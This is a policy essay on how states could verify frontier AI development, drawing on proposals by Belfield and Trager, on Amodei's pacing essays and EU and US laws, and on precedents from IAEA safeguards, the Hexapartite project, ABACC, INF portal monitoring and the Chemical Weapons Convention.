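Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts from a similar national layer. At first, companies would submit risk assessments before large training runs, and later they might need regulators' approval. Security rules, reports on how data centres use their chips, and independent tests before release would follow in stages.

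Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would sit above the regulators. Modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, it would monitor projects, meaning companies and their computing clusters, as well as national rules. At first its staff would only compare what companies had promised with what they published and what national testers found. Later they would check chips remotely, and finally they would visit data centres. Belfield regards the difference from the IAIO as one of degree, but it affects trust because inspectors who can inspect companies directly are harder for a government to deceive and also see more secrets.

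To reward countries for accepting inspection, members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries that the agency had found compliant. A handful of members could make this work, because the critical suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A registry of chips could begin with reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Belfield also argues that stockpiling would not help an excluded country for long, since each new generation of chips quickly makes the last one uncompetitive.

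Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips now make up a large share of Chinese compute, and DeepSeek reportedly used Huawei chips for some of V4's training. Two of his judgements from 2024 therefore look weaker now, that smuggling was small and that Chinese self-sufficiency in chips was years or decades away.

Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the US and China, Chinese objections to the export controls and Western fears of espionage. The nested arrangement would then apply only among members, and the agency would be a club that excludes China, the country with the strongest rival developers. In principle, China could still regain access to chips by meeting the standard, an option the export controls did not offer when he wrote.

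He also considers a joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together and gradually absorb the remaining projects. This would replace much of the competition that a nested arrangement preserves.

### An observatory that only gathers and reports

*The Case for a Global AI Observatory* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more modest body that would collect incident reports, keep a register of important AI systems and publish a regular account of the state of the technology. It would have no power to certify a country or punish a company.

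Governments could join the observatory easily, and countries without frontier developers would get a common set of facts. But the observatory would depend largely on what companies and states chose to tell it. A government that suspects its rival of hiding a training run would learn little from a register the rival fills in itself. The observatory therefore suits the outermost layer, where its staff could publish conclusions that a group of states had already checked.

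### Proposals from inside the industry

In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI developers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace AI development. Their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,134 signatories at launch, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The blogger thezvi reprinted the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories warn that automated AI research could speed up development beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

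The letter's signatories do not ask for a pause, and they do not specify who would observe whom. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter is therefore evidence of what at least one company would accept, as well as of what its staff believe, although it is easier to support the development of tools than to accept a particular inspector.

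Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further that September and proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, who are independent examiners, continuing access like that of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult.
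3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

These steps resemble the layers of a nested arrangement, but at the inner layer Amodei begins with private evaluators, whereas in the design by Trager and colleagues a public regulator with legal powers examines the company. A company can admit private evaluators without waiting for a law. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei argued that legislation takes time while AI advances quickly, and that evaluators would make voluntary standards easier to verify. However, a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment. A foreign government also has little reason to rely on evaluators whom an American company has chosen, unless the government can check their work.

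Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that the company had begun working with the evaluators by November. Amodei now described the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

Academic proposals by Trager and colleagues and by Belfield use access to chips to reward countries that accept oversight. If the United States withholds chips whatever China does, it removes that reward, and China's main remaining reasons to cooperate are a lower risk of disaster and the chance to observe American companies in return. Those reasons may be enough, but only if Chinese leaders take the risk seriously or value what they would see. Plan A, a more detailed proposal in which each country governs its own companies and checks the other's, relies on the same kind of exchange.

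Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. A coordinated slowdown would hurt a leading company less than slowing down alone, and tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. That does not make his argument wrong, but it gives other governments a reason to want someone other than the companies in charge of the second and third steps.

### What governments can already see by law

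The European Commission has had powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Developers must notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because the rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU, the Commission can investigate American and Chinese developers directly. This departs from strict nesting, in which only the home state gives a company orders. The rules don't cover a model that a foreign company uses internally without offering it in Europe.

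In the United States, individual states have led the way. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to publish a safety framework, which explains how they assess catastrophic risks, and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and dangers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular reports on a company's overall risks and a published review by at least one independent evaluator.

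California's law, SB 53, also covers the internal use of models, the stage that outsiders find hardest to observe. Large developers must give the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to the legal publisher Mondaq.

These laws give officials better information than they had before, but most of it comes from documents that the companies write about themselves. Some of the legislators behind these laws have also called on the companies to coordinate. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI argued that joint efforts to pace development were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

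Amodei's November essay sets out five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to pace the frontier. He treats these as a minimum and opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules, according to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A law with the five elements would give the United States a stronger national layer, but China and other governments would still need a way to check that American regulators were applying it.

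### When a government covers for its own champion

Suppose a country's leading AI company carries out a forbidden training run. The regulator knows, but the government wants the model and certifies that the company complied. In the earlier calculation, the chance that the regulator reports the breach falls from 0.9 to zero, so other states learn nothing through the chain. They have only their satellite images and chip sales, which reveal three breaches in ten. That detection rate is below the threshold of 1/3, so cheating would be worthwhile even for an ordinary prize.

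The IAIO's examination of how a regulator works would offer some protection, but it is better at finding weak regulators than dishonest ones. A dishonest regulator can show visitors well-trained staff and genuine files on every company except the one it is covering for.

The examiners can compare those files with a registry of chips. If sales records show 100,000 advanced chips in a country and its regulator's reports account for only 40,000, the examiners can ask about the other 60,000, and the government would have to explain them. The difference would not prove a breach, since those chips might be serving customers. Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO could track chips for this purpose.

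Outsiders could also inspect some companies directly. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared his agency's work to lift inspection, where a notice from an independent inspector is more convincing than one from the owner of the house. Under the IAIO design, the organization would normally inspect companies directly only for governments that request it, and a government with something to hide would not ask. A leading state could insist on sending its own inspectors as a condition of trade. Trager and colleagues warn that this would be controversial and might make the IAIO's certificate less valuable. Regional bodies offer a less one-sided arrangement, as Euratom and the joint Brazilian-Argentine agency do for nuclear material.

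If random visits by outside inspectors caught half of all breaches without the regulator's help, the overall chance of detection would rise from 0.3 to 0.65. That would deter cheating for an ordinary prize but not for the very large one, which requires a 0.78 chance of detection. A nested arrangement without any direct access therefore mainly suits governments that already trust each other's regulators. The United States and China would need a way to check AI development without relying on each other's regulators.

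The other states must also be willing to act on what they find. They could easily withdraw a small country's certificate, but doing the same to the United States or China would mean cutting off one of the world's largest markets. Trager and colleagues suggest that the countries with the most advanced AI industries might have reserved seats on the IAIO's board, as the leading nuclear countries do at the IAEA. Those countries might refuse to join without such influence, but an accused government could then influence the decision in its own case. The rules would at least need to bar it from voting on its own certificate.

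### A capable developer outside the arrangement

A small country might stay outside to attract developers who want to avoid oversight, becoming what Belfield calls a "compute haven". If it imports all its chips, the members can stop selling to it, and its developers will gradually fall behind. But that won't stop a training run on chips the country already has, so the members need to act while the data centre is still being built. Satellite images and sales records can alert them to the construction.

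Import restrictions would be less reliable. They can keep a company from selling its services openly in the members' markets, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. If the developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can download them without going through customs.

China would be much harder to exclude effectively. It has a large home market, makes some of its own chips and already operates under American export controls. Members could threaten to close their cloud services to Chinese models, some of which Amazon offers, but that would reduce Chinese companies' foreign sales without ending their research. Excluding China might mainly deprive members of whatever they could have learned about its laboratories if it had joined.

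If the United States stayed outside, the proposed sanctions would largely fail. Most AI compute is in the United States, and American companies design most of the leading chips and run many of the cloud services that other countries depend on. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory withhold chips and the machines for making them, but both rely on the United States for their security. Kumari reports that President Trump has opposed calls to slow AI development because he does not want to lose the American lead over China. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and adding members over time, but that group would have no force until it included the United States.

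Members can still watch one another while a capable developer remains outside, and sharing information reduces their lead only slightly. Limits on the pace of development reduce it more. If the members are eight months ahead of the outsider and want to stay at least four months ahead, they can delay development by a total of four months for extra caution, whether on one model or across several. After that, they would have to match the outsider's pace, accept a smaller lead or persuade the outsider to join.

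## Nuclear safeguards: inspecting a competitive civil industry

The IAEA, on which Belfield modelled his proposed agency, has inspected civil nuclear plants for more than sixty years but does not own or run them. Companies and governments do, and many of them compete to sell fuel, reactors and services. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and have placed all their nuclear material under the agency's safeguards.

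### How inspectors check a plant

The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* describes the routine at a plant that enriches uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. The routine begins before the plant exists:

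1. The state sends the IAEA the design as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors may visit before anyone pours the concrete, and later they walk through the building with the plans, looking for features that the plans do not show.
2. The operator records the nuclear material that enters, leaves or stays in the plant, and the state reports the totals to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors check the stock once a year. They also visit in between, often monthly, to weigh and sample cylinders of uranium.
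4. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. If the seal on a cylinder is intact, inspectors may not need to measure its contents again.

The accounting works because nobody can copy uranium, and it does not disappear. For each part of a plant, inspectors calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium-235, receives 5,000 kg and ships 4,800 kg. It should have 1,200 kg left. If inspectors find 1,190 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, or it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly wrong. If ordinary errors could produce a gap of 15 kg, inspectors can't conclude from a 10 kg gap that any uranium was stolen.

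Inspectors at enrichment plants aim to have every shipment available for checking and to verify at least 20 per cent, chosen at random. At 20 per cent, they have a one-in-five chance of picking a single falsified cylinder. If the operator has to falsify five, they have about a two-in-three chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.8^5 = 0.67). Handheld radiation detectors can expose an empty cylinder that should be full, but inspectors need laboratory samples to detect that someone has repeatedly removed very small amounts.

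Operators can also enter their figures in an electronic "mailbox" before they know whether an inspector is coming. An inspector who arrives unannounced compares the entries with what is in the plant. The IAEA says this can provide the same level of checking with fewer inspection days a year.

The inspectors cannot close a plant or fine its owner. If a country breaks its agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, and governments decide what to do.

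### What the numbers are for

The IAEA sets a significant quantity, which defines how much missing material matters, and a timeliness goal, which defines how quickly inspectors must notice it.

| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month, or 3 months if it is in used reactor fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month, or 3 months if it is in used reactor fuel |
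| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. The IAEA's definition, quoted in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies), allows for losses in manufacturing and distinguishes the figure from a critical mass, the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. Less enriched uranium has a higher limit and a longer deadline because a state would have to enrich it further before using it in a weapon. *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014) gives the deadlines for uranium.

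The deadlines are based on the time a state would need to turn the material into parts for a weapon. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that this estimate deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions, namely that the state already has the necessary factories, has tested its methods and has built the rest of the bomb. But if a state really is that well prepared and detection takes as long as the conversion, other governments have no time left to decide on a response before the state has a bomb. Meeting the deadline would then be more useful for learning of the bomb early than for preventing it.

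Inspectors at a large plant need seals, cameras and a view of the equipment as well as accounting. If the plant in the example were ten times as large and its measurements no more precise, ordinary measurement errors could hide 150 kg of uranium-235, twice the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until 1991, inspectors mainly checked the material and sites that states had declared. After the Gulf War that year, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work took place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. They had gone only to the buildings where Iraq had declared nuclear material, and the accounts for that material gave little sign of the work in the other buildings.

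*Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the American national laboratory PNNL, is part of a series on how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) responded to events in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model for an Additional Protocol, which states can add to their safeguards agreements. A state that adopts it must also report on uranium mines, on nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, and on the manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building at a site they are already inspecting. They can take dust samples, which may contain traces of secret work.

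Wider access put trade secrets at greater risk, which the protocols address. The version published by the UK Government (2024) requires the IAEA to take "every precaution" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets, and to keep inspections to the minimum needed for its purpose.

An AI inspectorate that audited only declared data centres would repeat the mistake the IAEA made in Iraq. It could confirm every figure in a developer's records while the forbidden training run took place in another building. Reports on chip purchases and power equipment would serve the same purpose as the wider declarations in the Additional Protocol. Dust sampling has no good equivalent for AI, because a training run leaves no residue that an inspector could collect months later.

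### How inspectors entered the centrifuge halls

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms move outwards. An enrichment plant links thousands of centrifuges in groups called cascades, and an operator who rearranges the pipes can use the same machines to make uranium for weapons. Inspectors who stay outside the cascade hall can check the declared cylinders going in and out, but they cannot tell whether someone is feeding in undeclared uranium or enriching uranium beyond the declared level.

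The companies had good reasons to keep inspectors out. Urenco, which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had created to enrich uranium commercially, competed with American suppliers. An inspector who learned its centrifuge design could pass it to a competitor or to a country that wanted a bomb. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at one of Urenco's Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

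In the PNNL interview, a former inspector recalls that the operator of Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused to let his colleagues in. Without access, the IAEA could not give other countries any assurance about what the plant was making. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) finds that such disputes delayed a standard approach to centrifuge plants for more than ten years.

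The Hexapartite Safeguards Project, which ran from about 1979 to 1983, ended the deadlock. It brought together the three Urenco countries, the United States, Japan and Australia, along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Some governments suspected that the United States wanted to stop others from enriching uranium at all. West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about whether NPT safeguards should cover undeclared activities. The participants left that dispute unsettled and negotiated over what an inspector could do inside a plant.

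They had many ways to divide the work between inspectors and plant staff. For a planned American plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures and narrowed them to ten candidates. The options for measuring radiation included these:

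- Inspectors install, check and repair their own instruments in the hall.
- Inspectors install the instruments, but plant staff replace faulty parts with sealed ones and the inspectors check the signals from elsewhere on the site.
- Plant staff carry the inspectors' sealed instruments through the hall while the inspectors wait outside.

The last option would have protected the technology best. But inspectors would have needed proof of where each instrument was and that staff had used it correctly, and Gordon and colleagues doubted that this was practical. Radiation readings also could not show whether someone had changed the pipes. Of the methods they selected, only a visual check of the equipment could confirm the layout.

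The Urenco countries found it hard to agree. By late 1981, according to Walker, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch government would make a separate agreement with the inspectors for Almelo. He concludes that the partnership probably slowed the talks but was still worth having, because shared ownership made it harder for any one country to misuse the technology and the three eventually accepted a common form of access.

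The project's solution was limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may ask to enter a cascade hall without warning, on random dates, and the operator has to admit them within two hours. That gives staff time to cover sensitive equipment, but probably not enough to remove illicit pipes and hide the evidence. Boyer puts the rate at 4 to 12 visits a year for all but the largest plants.

Inside, the inspectors follow an agreed route. They look for new valves, pipes leaving the hall and places where someone could add or withdraw uranium, and they may measure radiation. They do not need to see inside the centrifuges. The IAEA says operators should use curtains or covers only where keeping inspectors out of an area would not protect the secret well enough. Sensitive drawings can stay at the plant in a store that both the state and the agency have sealed.

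The visits alone would miss much. If the dates are random, the chance that at least one falls in a given month is about 65 per cent with 12 visits a year and only 29 per cent with four. The IAEA acknowledges weaknesses in the original approach and warns that some plants could produce a significant quantity sooner than people once thought. Since 1996, inspectors have also taken dust samples in cascade halls, which can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium above the declared level, even if the operator has since restored the original piping.

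The Hexapartite agreement is the closest precedent for inspecting AI companies that compete, and it offers some encouragement that inspection can be compatible with secrecy. Companies with a valuable and dangerous technology let foreign inspectors into the rooms where they used it, because the inspectors could get their evidence from the pipes without seeing the secret parts inside the machines. A visitor walking past the racks in a data centre would learn little about a developer's algorithms, but also little about whether the chips were training a forbidden model. AI inspectors therefore need an equivalent of the sealed instruments that Gordon and colleagues thought might be impracticable, though checking a digital signal may be easier than tracking a radiation detector around a hall was in 1981.

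### Two systems in which neighbours inspect first

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, began in 1958 with six members, including France and West Germany. European Commission inspectors visit nuclear companies directly, and the Commission can penalise those that break the rules. This gives the regional layer more power than it would have in a strictly nested arrangement.

When the NPT required IAEA safeguards as well, Euratom's members without nuclear weapons did not want a second inspectorate to repeat all the work. West German companies also feared industrial espionage. Under an agreement signed in 1973, the IAEA checks Euratom's findings and makes some measurements of its own. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, notes that EU countries accept Euratom's safeguards in addition to the IAEA's.

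Euratom's members accepted inspection partly because membership helped them obtain nuclear fuel and American technology. The rules for civil material also applied to all of them, including France after it built nuclear weapons. France shows that a nuclear-armed state can accept compulsory inspection of its civil industry while keeping its military work closed to inspectors.

Argentina and Brazil provide an example with only two countries. They had long competed for influence in South America, and both had nuclear programmes that were partly closed to international inspectors. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* describes them as "rivals rather than mortal enemies". Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues (2021), who work for the agency the two countries created, trace it to a process of building confidence and cooperating on civil nuclear energy. The formal steps then came quickly:

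- **November 1990:** The presidents announced a common accounting system and reciprocal inspections, and opened talks with the IAEA.
- **July 1991:** The countries renounced all nuclear explosives and created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).
- **December 1991:** Both countries, ABACC and the IAEA signed the Quadripartite Agreement, which took effect in 1994.

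ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. According to ABACC, these inspections had started by 1992, before the Quadripartite Agreement took effect. The IAEA now applies full safeguards in both countries. *The NSG decision on sensitive nuclear transfers* (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich, 2012) explains that the IAEA often inspects jointly with ABACC but has to reach its own conclusions. If the IAEA found a violation, it would refer the case to the Security Council, according to NTI, a non-profit group that works on nuclear security.

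Argentina and Brazil could each accept ABACC's inspections because the other accepted the same ones. Both had refused to join the NPT, which they considered unfair because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons. A bilateral treaty with equal terms avoided that objection. Both joined the NPT later in the 1990s.

Regional inspections can also become a reason to refuse deeper access. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that neither country intended to adopt the Additional Protocol and that the group of countries exporting nuclear technology had recognised the two countries' mutual inspections as an additional assurance. Other governments had to decide whether two friendly neighbours were inspecting each other closely enough.

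The United States and China could follow the same order as Argentina and Brazil, starting with reciprocal checks and adding an international body later. But they are starting from a worse position, because Argentina and Brazil had already improved their relations in the 1980s and neither was giving up a large lead over the other.

### Whether chips can play the part of fissile material

Belfield argues that advanced AI resembles nuclear energy in the ways that matter for inspection, since both depend on costly physical equipment. The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than that of nuclear equipment. Between six and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use nuclear products that exporting countries control, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. A registry of chips could therefore resemble a plant's records of its uranium.

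The nearest equivalent of a significant quantity is a limit on training compute, such as 10^26 FLOP. A state with half a significant quantity of plutonium gains nothing by waiting, but a smaller number of chips can reach the compute limit by running for longer. The limit therefore does not translate into a fixed number of chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, about 32,000 H100s could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and 8,000 could do it in a year.

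Another difficulty is that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has a physical lower limit. If the compute needed halved every year, an ability that now takes 10^26 FLOP would take 1.25 × 10^25 in three years. A limit meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability would therefore have to fall, yet Belfield describes regulatory thresholds as rising over time so that they cover only the few largest models. Rising thresholds keep inspectors' work manageable, but they eventually exempt models as capable as the ones that first caused concern.

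Inspectors also learn less from counting chips than from accounting for uranium. If an operator diverts 25 kg of uranium-235, the accounts no longer balance, but a developer can use its chips for a forbidden training run and still have every chip in its rack afterwards. In this respect chips are like centrifuges, since counting centrifuges does not show what they have produced. A trained model is also harder to control than enriched uranium, because a thief can copy the model's weights and leave the original in place.

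Inspectors could partly solve this by accounting for time on the chips. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its owner can explain 6.5 million of them, the chips could have performed at most about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the other 700,000, far below a limit of 10^26. But this works only if inspectors can check the explanations. A developer could record a training run as work for customers, and inspectors would have no test comparable to measuring uranium enrichment that could easily expose the lie.

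The comparison is even weaker if developers can spread training over many small sites. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive in that case, or if algorithms improved enough to reduce the need for compute. Harack and colleagues assume that both will happen and still conclude that states could verify rules about computation in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort to build the equipment. On their assumptions, inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones.

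The political bargain is also harder to reproduce. The NPT offered countries help with civil nuclear energy if they gave up weapons and accepted inspection. Access to American chips could be a similar reward for China, but only if the United States relaxed its export controls. The United States already has the most compute, so its main reward would be seeing what China is doing.

The NPT also treats the leading powers differently. The United States, China and the three other nuclear-armed members offer facilities for inspection voluntarily. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA's conclusion about these five countries covered only selected facilities, and that the countries could withdraw material from them. An AI treaty on the same model would exempt most of the world's frontier development. The Hexapartite project is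 a better starting point, because the United States and Britain promised to give inspectors the same access to their commercial centrifuge plants as countries without nuclear weapons do.

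## Arms control: how rivals have inspected each other

Nuclear safeguards cover civil industry, and the recognised nuclear powers can keep their weapons work away from inspectors. Some arms control treaties have gone further. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's officers examine missiles and measure nuclear explosions, and thousands of chemical plants are now open to inspection. In each case the parties agreed on a narrow set of things to check and kept the rest hidden.

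### Resident inspectors outside a missile factory

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the history published with the U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty* (1987). The main Soviet missile banned was the SS-20, which carried three warheads. Its factory, at Votkinsk in the Urals region, also assembled a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars, so the Soviet Union could have tried to ship SS-20s as SS-25s.

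FAS's *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, describes how up to 30 American inspectors guarded against this. From July 1988 they lived beside the plant and watched its exits day and night, but they could not go inside. The checks worked as follows:

1. The plant sent every vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile through a single gate and declared whether it contained a missile of that size.
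2. Inspectors could measure the vehicle. If the plant had declared no such missile, they could also look inside.
3. If there was a missile, an X-ray machine called CargoScan measured its second stage through the canister. The SS-20's was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres.
4. Eight times a year, inspectors could choose a missile and have the end of its canister opened.

A difference of 20 centimetres was enough to tell the missiles apart, and measuring it revealed little about how the SS-25 worked.

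Soviet inspectors had matching rights at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. They first used a tape measure and a fixed rod, according to FAS. If the Soviet Union went a year without assembling missiles that resembled the SS-20, both teams would have to leave.

CargoScan caused the most serious dispute. It was ready in January 1990, but Soviet officials objected to its operating procedures, the storage of its recordings and its X-ray safety. On 1 March they refused to let the Americans scan a railcar. The Americans kept watch over the car until 9 March, when the Soviets removed it and sent out two more missiles unscanned. The American commander used his right to have a canister opened instead. The US Secretary of State protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and scanning began by the end of the month, according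 to FAS. The Moscow Times (2015) reported that opponents of the treaty in Washington had been citing the CargoScan delays as proof that such agreements could not be verified. Negotiators of an AI agreement that depends on a new instrument should expect similar disputes and include a cruder check as a fallback.

The inspectors at Votkinsk could not have found missiles built elsewhere, and the treaty's other inspections covered only listed sites. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at short notice. It dropped the proposal when the Soviet Union seemed willing to accept, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same freedom in America.

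Satellites had to cover the rest of the country. The treaty forbade each side to interfere with the other's satellites or hide missiles from them. For up to three years, each side could also ask that, within six hours, the other open the roofs at a base for long-range mobile missiles and leave the missiles in view. AI developers could similarly idle a declared data centre at an agreed time, so that observers could see by satellite how much its heat output fell.

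Monitoring under the INF Treaty ended in May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, but American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START I, a later treaty on long-range weapons. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019. A different manufacturer had made the missile, so inspectors at the Votkinsk gate would not have seen it. American intelligence found it, but years of complaints did not persuade Russia to give it up.

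### Private chemical plants and an unused right

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the possession of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects for compliance. Many dangerous chemicals also have ordinary uses, so the convention defines a weapon by its purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. This rule, the general purpose criterion, also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

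Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that inspectors mostly rely on spot checks and judgements of risk, because the strict accounting used for uranium does not suit chemistry. Between 1997 and June 2014, inspectors visited over 2,000 of more than 5,000 declared industrial sites, according to the American Chemical Society. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) called for a return to the earlier rate of 241 industry inspections a year. If the OPCW spread these evenly over 5,000 sites, it would visit each one about once every 21 years, but it concentrates on the riskier plants.

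Under the convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site in the other's territory. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the procedure. The accused country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. It records the vehicles leaving the site until the inspectors can watch the exits themselves. No inspector may be a citizen of the accusing or the accused country.

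Once inside, the inspectors work under managed access, which lets the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may cover equipment, log off computers or limit laboratory tests to checking whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask inspectors to choose a random sample of buildings to inspect. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

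Managed access would need substantial changes for AI, because inspectors would have to examine the computers, which chemical inspectors can usually do without. The timetable is also too slow. With up to five days' warning, a developer could delete its files or send copies elsewhere, and inspectors watching for lorries at the gates would not notice.

No country has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but did not ask for one. A government that requests an inspection has to openly accuse another country and disclose supporting information, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. These risks probably explain the lack of requests better than fear of a veto does, because blocking an inspection takes three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council.

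Syria shows what can remain hidden when inspectors work mainly from a country's own declarations. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and by 2016 its declared weapons programme appeared to be gone. According to SIPRI, a Swedish arms research institute, OPCW investigations later proved that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. The OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026) describes 11 years of gaps and inconsistencies in Syria's declaration. OPCW staff made many visits to undeclared sites in 2025, after the Assad government fell.

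*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing suspected sites. An inspection might have produced evidence that more countries would have accepted. But Russia was protecting Syria, and proof of a violation would not have forced Syria to give up its weapons.

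### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused country or its ally may have a veto. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States abandoned the talks in 2001, arguing that inspections would endanger secrets without reliably catching violators.

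The argument had some merit. A laboratory can make vaccines and weapons with much of the same equipment, and it can destroy a culture before inspectors arrive and regrow it later from a small sample. AI models are as easy to hide, but training a frontier model still requires a very large data centre, while a biological weapons laboratory can fit in an ordinary building. Inspection is therefore more promising for AI than for biology, at least while frontier training needs such large sites.

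### Shared flights and shared experiments

The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory. Visitors gave 72 hours' notice, and officers from the observed country flew with them. The treaty limited the cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a lorry. Any member could obtain the pictures. The flights could not show the inside of buildings, and the notice period gave a country three days to move equipment under a roof.

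The pictures shared under the Open Skies Treaty were most useful to countries without good satellites. The United States, which needed them less, withdrew in 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia. Russia left in 2021, and the treaty continues among the other members. Similar flights over data centres would add little to commercial satellite images, but images that every party had helped to collect would be harder to dismiss as fabricated.

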